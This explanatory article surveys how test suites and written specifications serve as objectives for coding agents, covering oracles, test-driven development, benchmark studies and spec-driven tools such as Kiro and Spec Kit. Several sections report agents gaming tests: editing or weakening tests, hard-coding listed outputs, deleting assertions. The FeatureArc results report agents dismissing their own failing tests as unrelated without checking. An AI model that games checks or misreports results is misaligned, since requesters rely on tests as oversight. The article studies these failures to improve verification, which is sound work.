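# Test suites and written specifications as objectives for coding agents

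## What makes a goal checkable for a coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands, repeating these steps until it judges a programming task done. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The person assigning the task has to convey what to build and later find out whether the agent built it. A test suite can serve both purposes. It is a set of automated checks that run a program on chosen inputs and compare its behaviour with an expected result, and an agent can rerun it while editing the code until every check passes. A specification, or spec, is a statement of what software must do, given in prose, tests, a formal language or an existing program that the new one has to match. An executable specification is one that a machine can run against the code to check whether the code meets it.

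Programmers used tests and specifications in this way long before language models. They matter more with agents, because agents write more code than anyone reads. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBench* that on long tasks the test suite then becomes the only form of oversight. It is therefore important that the tests closely match what the requester wanted.

### The agent loop

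*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex. A surrounding program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model either requests a tool call, such as reading a file or running the tests, or writes a final message, which ends the cycle. When the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

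Nothing in that cycle shows that the code works. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, an agent without a check it can run can only go by whether the work "looks done", and the user has to find every mistake by hand. With a check, the agent can run it, read the failure, edit the code and try again. The check can be almost anything that gives a readable pass or fail, such as a test suite, a compiler's exit code, a script that compares output with a stored file, or a screenshot to compare with a design.

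How soon the signal arrives also matters. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* contrasts fast feedback with ordinary practice, where confirmation that code works comes from an automated build after minutes, from a tester after days and from real use after weeks. An agent that finishes an edit in a minute gets little from a result that arrives days later, unless a person passes it back to the agent.

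An agent with a fast check can run for a long time. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports single Codex runs of more than six hours at OpenAI, often while the staff slept. The team had first made the application's logs and performance figures readable to the agent. This made requests such as keeping startup under 800 milliseconds practical, because the agent could measure the result itself. *Running a Codex Agent for 42h* describes a software migration in 18 checkpoints, each of which had to pass several layers of tests and a design review before the next one began. These accounts, one by a vendor and the other by an enthusiast, show that such runs happen but not how often they succeed.

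OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a command called `/goal`, which keeps the agent working until a stated condition holds. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* advises users to settle what "done" means before the run starts. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that in Claude Code, a second, smaller model reads the conversation after each turn and decides whether the condition holds. This model doesn't run commands, so it can judge only by what the agent has already put in the conversation. Anthropic recommends that a condition name a measurable end state, a way to prove it, and anything that must stay unchanged, for example that "no other test file is modified". That last constraint matters because an agent can make tests pass by editing them.

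### Tests and their oracles

A unit test checks one function or other small piece of a program. An integration test runs several pieces together, such as the code and its database, and an end-to-end test operates the whole application as a user would. Unit tests run fast and point to the faulty piece, but they miss failures that arise only when pieces interact.

Take a small request: write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The requester supplies two unit tests.

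```
median([3, 1, 2])       == 2
median([9, 4, 7, 1, 5]) == 5
```

A test has an input, a program, an output and an oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. In `assert median([9, 1, 5]) == 5`, the oracle is the expected value on the right. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models, and argue that the first question about any oracle is where its authority comes from. If a person worked out the 5 from the definition of a median, the test has the authority of that definition. If an agent ran its own function and copied the answer into the test, the line looks identical but has only the authority of the code. Such a test will catch later changes in the function's output, but will miss a bug that was already there.

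Now consider three programs.

- **Program A** sorts the list and returns the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values if the length is even.
- **Program B** is a lookup table. It holds the two lists above with their answers and returns 0 for anything else.
- **Program C** sorts the list and always returns a single element, the upper of the two middle ones when the length is even. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, where most people would expect 2.5.

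All three pass both tests.

### False passes and false fails

Let $I$ be the set of programs the requester would accept and $T$ the set of programs that pass the tests. A false pass is a program in $T$ but not in $I$, and a false fail is a program in $I$ but not in $T$. Program A is in both sets. Program B is a false pass, and so is C if the requester had the usual definition in mind.

An older, formal version of this distinction appears in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, where Barr, Harman and colleagues imagine a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. They call a real oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Applied to whole programs rather than single test runs, soundness means $T \subseteq I$ (no false passes) and completeness means $I \subseteq T$ (no false fails). Nobody has the ground truth except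 in trivial cases. False passes are normal in testing because a suite samples a tiny part of the possible inputs. Sion and April (2026) note in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that far more programs therefore pass the tests an agent can see than meet the specification.

False fails usually come from tests that require a detail the request left open. For example, a test might require `median([])` to raise an error with the exact text "median of empty list". A program that raises the same error in other words would fail, even though the requester would accept it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a real case from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents try to resolve issues from open-source projects. The issue reported that a library ignored one of its parameters. The hidden test passed only if the new code issued a deprecation warning with a particular wording, which the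 developers had settled in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for underspecified descriptions. Those figures are probably too high, because an objection from any one of a task's three reviewers was enough to flag it.

The boundaries of $I$ can be unclear. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that each system has a single true oracle, because engineers and users may disagree about what the system should do. As a working rule, it lets whoever wrote a code change decide. The two-set model needs a convention like this to give "false pass" a definite meaning.

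### Three ways to tighten the median

The requester could add a third test, `median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5`. Program C returns 3 and fails. Program B also fails, but adding one entry to its table makes it pass, and a table can be extended this way to pass any finite list of examples. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) raises this worry about coding agents, which can read the samples in a test file and return the listed outputs without implementing the behaviour.

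A property-based test is harder to satisfy with a table. It states a rule for all inputs and tries the rule on many generated ones, a method that began in 2000 with QuickCheck, a library for the Haskell language. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) expresses the aim as

$$\forall x \in X:\ pre(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x))$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs, $pre$ picks out the valid ones, $f$ is the program and $P$ is the property. Since $X$ is usually too big to enumerate, the test draws a sample. Hypothesis, the Python library for this, draws 100 inputs by default.

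A natural property for the median is that at least half the elements are less than or equal to the result, and at least half are greater than or equal to it. Program B almost certainly fails within 100 random lists, because it returns 0 for nearly all of them. Program C passes, because the property allows any value from one middle element to the other. For 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, and three of the four elements are at or below 3 while two are at or above it. The third test catches C and the property catches B, but a version of C with a special case for the list 4, 1, 3, 2 would pass both. A pass also counts only for the inputs that the library generated, and *From Prose to Properties* (2026) states explicitly that it does not prove the property for all inputs.

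Good properties are hard to write, and *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) reports that practitioners see this as the main obstacle to using property-based testing. For example, the five-line sample test on the front page of the Hypothesis documentation checks a sorting function on random lists of numbers. The output must contain the same set of values as the input, and each element must be less than or equal to the next. A function that drops duplicates wrongly passes, because comparing sets ignores repeats. The generator can also produce NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number", which is neither less than nor equal to anything. Every sorting function therefore fails on a list that holds NaN and another number, which is a false failure for anyone who never meant to sort NaN.

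The third option is a clearer sentence: "For a list of even length, return the mean of the two middle values." This changes $I$ by excluding C. Under the original wording, C's status was open to argument, since Python's standard library includes a function, `median_high`, that returns exactly what C returns. But the new sentence can't reject a program by itself; someone still has to read the code or turn the sentence into a test. It also leaves open what the function should do with an empty list, whether it may reorder the caller's list while sorting it, and how slow it may be.

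### From prose to proof

An acceptance criterion is a form of specification that states a condition under which the requester will accept a piece of work. People often write it in a fixed "given, when, then" pattern, which some tools can convert into tests.

| Form | For the median function | What gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | "Return the median of a list of numbers" | A reader |
| Acceptance criterion | Given the list 4, 1, 3, 2, when a caller asks for the median, then the answer is 2.5 | A person, or a test built from the steps |
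| Example test | `median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5` | A test runner, for one input |
| Property | At least half the elements lie on or below the result, and at least half on or above it | A testing library, for the inputs it generates |
| Reference implementation | The same answer as Python's `statistics.median` | A script that runs both programs and compares them |
| Formal specification and proof | A logical formula that relates every valid list to its result | A proof checker, for all valid inputs |

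Further down the table, a machine does more of the judging, but the specification doesn't necessarily match the requester's intent more closely. A reference implementation, which is an existing program taken as correct, determines every detail, including ones nobody cares about. A proof covers every valid input, but it only shows that the program satisfies the formula, so a proof checker will accept Program C if the formula is the half-and-half property. The specification-first tools that appeared in 2025 work mostly near the top of the table, where an agent plans and writes code from prose and acceptance criteria.

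Sion and April distinguish four places where such a chain can break. The specification may misstate what people want, the program may depart from the specification, the visible tests may cover only part of the specification, and the real environment may differ from the one the specification's writers assumed. Checking a program against its specification addresses only the second problem. No test derived from "return the median" could have shown the requester that the even-length rule was missing.

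### Visible and held-out tests

The agent can see the results of visible tests while it works. The requester keeps held-out tests from the agent and runs them only to judge its finished work. For the median, a held-out test that `median([10, 20])` equals 15 would expose both B and C, and the agent could not add the answer to a table. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, SpecBench, the visible tests for a database check each query feature alone, while the held-out tests combine features in a single query.

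A held-out test suite is still a finite sample, and it has errors. It can miss behaviour that the specification requires, and it can test for behaviour that the specification doesn't require. Sion and April encountered the second problem in a pilot on 20 small programming tasks. Only one program failed its hidden tests, and it failed on negative values of an input, which the task description didn't say how to handle.

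### Incomplete tests and agents that exploit them

Goodhart's law holds that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. A pass rate is good evidence about code whose author never saw the tests, but it is weaker evidence if an agent kept editing the code until those tests passed.

An incomplete test suite is a separate problem from an agent that exploits it. The two odd-length tests were incomplete before any agent ran, because some programs lie in $T$ but outside $I$. Whether an agent exploited the tests depends on how it came to submit such a program. Program C could easily be an honest mistake by an agent that thought of the median as the middle element, tried two odd lists and stopped, but nobody trying to compute medians would write Program B.

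Incomplete tests do not always lead to the bad outcome, either. In the main part of Sion and April's study, an agent built three small services, five times each, from precise specifications and a few visible tests of ordinary cases. All 15 final programs passed the hidden suites. Agents have done less well on larger tasks. Zhao and colleagues call any shortfall on held-out tests reward hacking, though the term more often means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose. By their definition, B and C are both reward hacking. Telling the two apart requires reading the code or the record of the agent's work, because both programs pass every visible test and fail the held-out one.

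## Does it help to write the tests before the agent writes the code?

Test-driven development (TDD) reverses the usual order of programming. The programmer first writes a test that fails, then writes the code that makes it pass. Kent Beck was demonstrating the method by 1995 and later wrote a book about it. People came to use the name for quite different practices, so in *Canon TDD* Beck restated the steps:

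1. List the cases that the new behaviour has to handle.
2. Turn exactly one of them into a runnable test.
3. Change the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass, adding new cases to the list as they come up.
4. If necessary, refactor, which means improving the structure of the code without changing what it does.
5. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

For the median function, the test list might have three cases: an odd-length input, an even-length input and an empty input. The programmer writes the odd-length test, sees it fail because the function doesn't exist yet, and writes code that returns the middle element. That code may well be Program C, which returns the upper of the two middle elements when the length is even. The even-length test, which comes next, exposes this error. Much of the benefit here comes from step 1, because a programmer who lists the even-length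 case has to decide what the function should return for it.

Beck also names some common mistakes, such as deleting assertions so that a test passes, or running the code and pasting its output into the test as the expected value. Agents can do both. Beck also considers it a mistake to write all the tests before any code, since getting the first one to pass may change a decision that affects the rest. Most of the test-first experiments below do this.

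### What changes when an agent writes the code

Cui (2025), in *Tests as Prompt*, defends giving a language model all the tests at once, arguing that a strong model should be able to read five tests in one prompt and write code that passes them all without first seeing any fail. Other systems keep the test-driven loop but omit another part of the practice. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, reviewed 87 papers and supporting records and classified them by which decision a test changes. They warn that writing a test first doesn't show that anyone saw it fail, and that repeated editing isn't the same as refactoring.

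Either a person or the agent itself can write the tests. *TDD-Agent* (2026) makes the agent submit unit tests before it writes the implementation, which forces it to settle what the function should do. However, the tests and the code can share the same misunderstanding. If an agent thinks that the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 3, its test will expect 3 and its code will return 3. A second agent can write the tests instead, though this helps less if it has read the first agent's code or reasoning. Sion and April planted 46 faults in their small services and found that a checking agent with a fresh context caught more of them than the builder's own tests did. Using another provider's model for the checking brought no further improvement.

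The order of work also affects the tests themselves. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), tests that five models wrote before the code caught between 7.9% and 17.7% more faults, depending on the model, than tests they wrote after it. This is a reason to write tests first, but it doesn't show that the code was better.

A new test that already passes before the change provides no evidence about the change. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a strict TDD prompt that tells the agent to run the new test and confirm that it "fails for the right reason", rather than because of a broken import. An agent may ignore a prompt, but the program around the agent can enforce a test loop by running the tests itself. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), a paper on building web applications, compares these approaches. In one condition, the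 agent gets test tools and TDD instructions and uses them as it likes. In others, the surrounding system runs the tests and enforces retries.

Whether the agent may edit the test is a harder choice. TDD-Agent allows it, which is sensible when the agent wrote the test and may have made a mistake. But when a test passes after an edit, the edit may have corrected the test or weakened it. Liang and colleagues point out that telling these apart requires a record of what changed and why. *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (2026) describes a stricter rule for refactoring existing code, under which the agent could modify test files only in rare cases, such as when it renamed a variable.

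Tests can clarify the task before an agent writes any code, provide feedback on each attempt, and be used to choose among several finished programs. A comparison of agents with and without tests may measure all three effects together, along with the effect of any extra computation.

### Tests as a statement of the task

Cui's benchmark, WebApp1K, uses tests only to describe what the model should build. Each of its 1,000 tasks asks for a small web application, such as a page for commenting on a blog post. The prompt contains little besides two tests, and the model gets no feedback. Of 19 models, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, succeeding on 95.2% of tasks at the first attempt, while the worst succeeded on 6.8%. The weaker models often built a working feature but missed details that the tests required, such as the exact text of a message. When Cui changed the tests to accept the model's own choices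 for these details, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 30.2% to 88.5%. Cui calls this second approach test-last development, but no model worked from a prose description, so the comparison can't show whether tests work better than prose.

Cui also merged pairs of tasks, so that each prompt held four tests for two features. o1-preview's success rate fell from 95.2% to 65.2%. If its successes on the two features were independent, the rate would be about $0.952^2 \approx 91\%$, so it had some difficulty reading both sets of tests together. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 75%, close to the 78% predicted by the same calculation. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better on prompts this short.

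*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) checks more directly whether models treat tests as a specification. It keeps the test inputs fixed and changes the expected outputs to fit one of two rules. For removing duplicates from a list, for example, one rule keeps the original order and the other sorts the result. A model passes if it follows each rule when given the matching tests. The models did so on 24.2% to 65.8% of the paired tasks, even though they could implement the rules when the prompt stated them in words. Qwen3.5, one of Alibaba's models, followed the first rule 65% of the time when the tests matched the second.

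For these models, a sentence was clearer than the tests. "Return the mean of the two middle values" would probably help them more than another example, though a requester can give both. Liang and colleagues also report mixed results for a study called SecTDD, which gave a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, either no tests or all the available ones. With the tests, the share of programs that were both correct and secure on hidden tests rose from 15.6% to 40.0% on one benchmark and fell from 45.5% to 41.8% on another. The benchmarks had only nine and eleven tasks.

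### Tests as feedback

Test feedback works well when the tests are correct. In *TDFlow*, Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025) gave agents the human-written tests that SWE-bench normally hides. Their system, also called TDFlow, divides the work between several sub-agents. One reads the code and proposes a patch, but can't edit files or run commands. The system applies the patch and runs the tests. For each failing test, another sub-agent investigates with a debugger and writes a report. The first sub-agent uses these reports in its next attempt.

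On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, TDFlow solved 88.8% of tasks with GPT-4.1. Four other systems with the same model and tests solved between 47.8% and 61.0%, so TDFlow's advantage must come from how it used the tests and from the rest of its design. TDFlow was also the most expensive, at $1.51 per task compared with $0.53 to $1.32 for the others.

Han and colleagues then ran TDFlow with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 tasks that passed OpenAI's screening. It solved 94.3% with the human-written tests and 68.0% when Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the tests. Bad tests seem to explain most of this difference. The success rate was 93.3% on tasks where every generated test was valid, meaning that it failed on the old code and passed on the official fix, although those tasks may also have been easier. Models have trouble writing valid tests. *REAgent* (2026) reports that only 23% to 46% of its generated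 tests were correct by a similar standard, although even imperfect ones helped its agents. In the 94.3% result, the agent could see the tests that graded its work, so the result shows only that an agent can reach a target that people have already defined.

Tests that an agent writes for its own use seem much less valuable. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 runs of a minimal agent program called mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of tasks and created a test file on 2.4%, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and created one on 97.6%. Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt to ask two models to write new test files and two others not to. They also counted tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that vendors charge for.

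| Model | New instruction | Solved before, of 500 | Solved after | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

None of the changes in tasks solved is statistically significant, but a modest effect is still possible. Kimi K2's result is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run the project's existing tests and quick checks on the command line, so the experiment measures the value of new test files, not testing in general.

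These agents did not practise TDD either. In the original runs that solved their task and included a test file, the agent created its first test file about 41% of the way through on average. The test files also contained several times as many print statements as assertions, so the agents seem to have used the files mainly to examine the program.

*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to the same code in stages, found that whether an agent's own test passes barely predicts success. Agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own test passing, and 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 50.4% of all stages. When the agent's own test failed at the end, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present in 321 of 367 cases. It had run the test on the starting code to check this in only 23 of those 321 cases.

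Asking for more self-checking didn't help either. Mohsin and colleagues told an agent to assume its patch was wrong and audit it up to three times, partly by writing new tests. The agent solved 36.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 37.8% for a single attempt without audits, and took 4.6 times as many steps.

### Telling an agent to follow TDD

If self-written tests are weak feedback, telling an agent to write them first shouldn't help much. Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) tested this prediction in *TDAD*, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small model running on consumer hardware. They compared a plain prompt, a prompt with test-driven development (TDD) instructions, and TDD instructions plus a map from each source file to its related tests, which let the agent look up which existing tests its change might break. They counted regressions, which are tests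 that passed before the agent's change and failed after it.

| | Plain prompt | TDD instructions | TDD and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Regressions | 562 of 9,245 tests (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Patches with at least one regression | 26 | 25 | 25 |

Alonso and colleagues call the rise in regressions under TDD instructions a "TDD prompting paradox". They suggest that long instructions left the small model less room for the code, and that the agent attempted more ambitious fixes without knowing which tests were at risk.

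However, the last row of the table shows that about the same number of patches broke something in each condition, and the regression totals depend heavily on a few patches that broke many tests. Three tasks from the Django project account for 603 of the 799 regressions under TDD instructions, and two from the astropy project account for 402 of the 562 under the plain prompt. With the map, the agent broke 12 tests on one of those astropy tasks and submitted no patch for the other. The TDD instructions didn't help this model solve more tasks, but the evidence that they made it break more tests is weak, and some of the map's apparent benefit may be luck. In a follow-up with a different model and 25 tasks, adding the map raised the number solved from six to eight, with no regressions in either condition.

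TDD skills, instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, have a similar record. Liang and colleagues quote two results from *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), both for Claude Code with the small model Haiku 4.5. One skill raised the pass rate on 14 tasks from 21.4% to 28.6%, a difference of one task, and increased average use from 83,000 to 148,000 tokens. Another lowered the pass rate on ten tasks from 80% to 70%, also a difference of one task, and cut use from 374,000 to 236,000 tokens.

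One possible explanation is that agents already do part of what the instructions ask. Before any extra training, Mohsin and colleagues' model reproduced the problem before editing in 94.4% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified. But its median test contained no assertions, so it was following the order of TDD without the checking. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it reproduced the problem first in only 7.1% of attempts, so an instruction could make more of a difference there.

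### Tests as a filter

Using tests to choose between programs is older than today's coding agents. CodeT (2023) had a model generate both solutions and tests, ran the solutions on the tests, and selected solutions by how well the two agreed. AgentCoder (2024) gave programming, test design and test execution to separate agents. Agreement is a useful signal, but programs and tests from the same model can share a mistake. Later systems that work on whole repositories have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

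Mohsin and colleagues use the old code to check whether a test detects the fault. Their agent produces up to eight candidate patches, each combining a place to edit with a way of repairing the fault, and writes a script to reproduce the reported problem. The system runs the script with and without the patch. If the script passes both times, it never exercised the fault, and the candidate scores zero. If it fails without the patch and passes with it, the candidate scores 1.0, or 1.2 if the project's existing tests also pass and the script runs the changed lines. The search stops once a candidate scores at least 1.0.

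With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the system solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified. A baseline that made eight attempts at every task solved 46.8% and took about twice as many steps. Without the run on the unpatched code, the score dropped to 47.4%. Part of that drop occurs because the system also uses that run to abandon unpromising places to edit, which is worth 1.6 points by itself. Still, the result suggests that Beck's requirement of a failing test is valuable even when the system checks it after the agent has written the patch, so whether the test fails on the old code may matter more than whether it was written first.

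A separate experiment in the same paper isolates the filter's effect more cleanly. Mohsin and colleagues trained the model with a reward for writing tests that reject wrong patches, then used it only to check patches written by the original model. The share of tasks solved rose from 31.9% to 36.5% on 270 tasks held out of training.

Good human-written tests can also be used to filter generated patches. In Han and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Lite, Agentless generated up to 40 patches per task and used the supplied tests to select one. It outperformed the other three baselines and cost the least of all five systems.

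### Which use of tests is worth the cost?

The evidence best supports giving the agent feedback from correct tests written by someone else. This feedback produced the largest gains when agents fixed bugs in existing Python projects. It cost about $1.50 per task with 2025 models, not counting the time a person spends writing the tests.

Filtering is a reasonable choice when nobody can supply such tests. Mohsin and colleagues' search solved 52.8% of tasks, compared with 37.8% for a single attempt, but took 3.2 times as many steps. The evidence is weakest for using tests to state the task. Models can build small features from tests alone, but they follow a clear sentence more reliably, and the experiments with larger programs don't separate the effect of stating the task through tests from the effect of feedback.

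Simply telling an agent to write tests first has shown no reliable benefit, and the extra tests can use many tokens. Kimi K2 used about half as many input tokens when told not to write them. Most of this evidence comes from bug fixes, and much of it from small or older models. We can infer little from it about new software, where Beck's list of cases might help most because nobody has yet decided how the program should behave.

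## How do the specification-first tools work?

With Beck's list of cases, a programmer decides how new software should behave before writing it. Spec-driven development (SDD) takes this further. The requester and the agent first agree on a written specification, and the agent then plans and codes from it. Several tools for this appeared in 2025. Amazon released a preview of Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent, in July. GitHub's Spec Kit and the first products of Tessl, a London start-up, followed in September, and Fission-AI's open-source OpenSpec also came out that year. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, nearly all added since the start of 2025.

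In these tools, a specification is one or more plain text files that the agent usually drafts and a person corrects. Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried Kiro, Spec Kit and Tessl in September 2025. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025), she distinguishes specifications from standing context, such as coding rules, which applies to every task in a project. Later papers have adopted her terms.

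### A password reset in Kiro

Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* describes how the agent turns a short request, such as "Let users reset a forgotten password," into three files. The agent first drafts `requirements.md`, which states what the system should do, and waits for the user to correct and confirm it. It then writes `design.md`, which covers architecture, data and error handling, and finally `tasks.md`, which lists the implementation steps.

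The requirements follow EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, a sentence pattern that Mavin and three co-authors published in 2009. Each sentence names a condition and the system's response. WHEN introduces an event, WHILE a lasting state, and IF ... THEN an error or other unwanted condition. For the password reset, the file might contain these:

1. WHEN a visitor enters the email address of an account, THE SYSTEM SHALL send a reset link to that address.
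2. IF no account has that address, THEN THE SYSTEM SHALL send nothing and show the same message as for an existing account.
3. WHEN a user submits a new password through a reset link, THE SYSTEM SHALL replace the old password.
4. IF the link is more than 30 minutes old or someone has already used it, THEN THE SYSTEM SHALL reject the new password and keep the current one.

Kiro also uses these sentences as acceptance criteria, but a scenario with actual values is easier to discuss. A scenario for requirement 4 could be "Given that Ana requested a link at 10:00 and used it to change her password at 10:05, when someone submits another password through the same link at 10:10, then the system rejects it and Ana's password from 10:05 still works."

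The design file might add that the database stores each link's secret code only as a hash, a scrambled form that someone who steals the database can't use to recover the link. None of the acceptance criteria covers this, because users would never notice the difference.

Each task lists the requirements it serves by number, for example "Build the new-password page and reject old or used links (3, 4)". Writing tests often comes last in the task list, though Kiro's guide explains how to use a "steering" file, Kiro's term for a file of standing context, to ask for tests first.

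### Checking the requirements before the code

Requirements 3 and 4 contradict each other. If a user submits a new password through a link that is 40 minutes old, the new password replaces the old one under requirement 3, but the old one stays in place under requirement 4. Most people would read requirement 4 as an exception to requirement 3, but the two are strictly consistent only if requirement 3 specifies "a valid reset link".

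Since May 2026, Kiro has offered an optional analysis that looks for such conflicts before the design phase. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* explains the steps. A language model first rewrites vague requirements and adds missing error cases. In the article's example, about deleting a rental property's record, five criteria became eight. The model then translates each requirement into a logical formula several times. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once, groups the translations that mean the same thing. If the model keeps producing a few different meanings, Kiro treats the sentence as ambiguous and asks the user to choose. For requirement 4, it might ask whether the 30 minutes start when the visitor requests the link or when the email goes out. Finally, the solver searches for situations in which two rules require incompatible results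 or no rule applies.

Requirements can conflict in purpose without contradicting each other logically. A sample requirement in Kiro's documentation makes the system display "Email already registered" when someone signs up with an address that already has an account. Requirement 2 is meant to stop strangers from finding out who has an account, but this message reveals it. The solver would not detect the conflict, because the two rules concern different events and different messages. Kiro also has a model pick out surprising consequences of the rules, which might catch the problem, but a reader who knows why requirement 2 exists is more likely to notice it.

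The solver can also report conflicts in situations that never arise, because it lacks facts that nobody writes down, such as that a customer can't cancel an order before placing it. It also can't determine whether the requirements are the right ones. Kiro's article says there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". According to Kiro's *Analyze Requirements*, the analysis takes minutes, and users can skip it for small specifications.

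### From requirements to tests

Of the four tools, Kiro has the most direct route from a requirement to a test. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* uses the example of a traffic-light simulator in which two directions must never be green at once. The agent restates this requirement as a property: for any sequence of operations, at most one direction has a green signal. It then writes a property-based test with the Hypothesis library, including the code that generates random sequences of operations, and links the test to the requirement. When the test fails, Hypothesis looks for a smaller input that still fails. If the program might be right and the specification wrong, Kiro asks the user whether to change the code, the specification or the test.

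A test of this kind for requirements 3 and 4 could look like this:

```python
@given(minutes=st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=60))
def test_link_expires_and_works_once(minutes):
    site = Site(email="ana@example.org", password="old")
    link = site.request_reset("ana@example.org")
    site.advance_clock(minutes)
    site.submit(link, "first")
    site.submit(link, "second")
    expected = "first" if minutes <= 30 else "old"
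    assert site.accepts("ana@example.org", expected)
```

The test waits a random number of minutes and then uses the link twice, with different passwords. A site that lets people reuse links ends up with the password "second" and fails. But a site that accepts any password would pass, because the test never tries a wrong one. If the agent had drawn the delay from 0 to 20 minutes, a site whose links never expire would pass too. Someone has to read both the property and the generator to notice these gaps.

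| Step | What a machine can check | What a reader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| One-line request | Nothing | Whether people need this feature |
| EARS requirements | Whether each sentence fits the pattern, and whether any two conflict | Whether 30 minutes is right, and what is missing |
| Acceptance criterion | Whether the program behaves this way, once it is a test | Whether this case matters |
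| Design | Whether the files and libraries it names exist | Whether it is secure and suits the rest of the system |
| Tasks | Whether some task cites each requirement | Whether completing the tasks would deliver the feature |
| Test | Whether the program passes, for the inputs tried | Whether the test expresses the requirement |

For example, the four requirements don't mention sessions that are already open. A thief who is logged in when Ana resets her password may stay logged in even if every test passes. A model may suggest this case, but the requester has to decide what should happen.

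According to Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests*, property-based testing works only in the desktop editor, and the tests are optional by default, so a user can finish a feature without running any. Some requirements don't suit the method. For example, Requirement 1 depends on an email service, which a test would have to imitate.

### Spec Kit

Spec Kit has no agent of its own. It installs templates, scripts and commands in a project, and the user's agent, such as GitHub Copilot or Claude Code, carries them out. GitHub's *Spec Kit* lists five steps:

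1. `constitution` records principles for every change, such as "notify the owner of any change to an account". A project does this once.
2. `specify` expands a short description of what to build, and why, into a detailed specification.
3. `plan` adds the technical side, including the programming language, the architecture and company rules.
4. `tasks` divides the plan into small pieces of work.
5. `implement` has the agent carry them out.

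Optional commands prompt the user to clarify vague points, check the documents against each other, and generate checklists for the requirements, which GitHub compares to "unit tests for English". Unlike unit tests, the checklists depend on a model's interpretation of the text, and Böckeler warns that there is no guarantee the agent will follow them. The consistency check runs before implementation, so it does not cover the code.

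GitHub also writes that specifications "become executable", meaning that an agent can turn them into working software. But a machine can't check code by running a Spec Kit specification against it, so the requester depends on whatever tests the tasks produce. GitHub's launch announcement, *Spec-driven development with AI*, calls for tasks small enough to implement and test in isolation, and makes the developer responsible for verifying the documents at each phase.

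### How long a specification lasts

Suppose that six months later someone wants reset links to expire after 15 minutes. How the team makes the change depends on which of Böckeler's three levels it works at. In *spec-first* development, the specification guided the original work, but the team has since deleted it or let it go stale, so the team must write a new one for this change. In *spec-anchored* development, the team has kept the specification and updates it along with the code. In *spec-as-source* development, people edit only the specification, and a tool regenerates the code.

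Böckeler classed Kiro as mostly spec-first because she found no examples of its requirements files being kept after a single task. She classed Spec Kit the same way, although GitHub calls its specifications "living" documents. Spec Kit created a version-control branch for each specification, which suggested to her that the specification was meant to last only for one change request.

Fission-AI's *OpenSpec* is built to be spec-anchored. The command `/opsx:propose add-password-reset` would create a folder with a proposal, requirements and scenarios, a design and a task list. `/opsx:apply` has the agent do the tasks. `/opsx:archive` then archives the folder and, according to the *OpenSpec Overview*, merges its "delta" specifications into the main ones, which describe the system's current behaviour. The main specification for user accounts would gain the four requirements. The 15-minute change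 would get its own folder with one modified requirement, and archiving it would replace the old number in the main specification.

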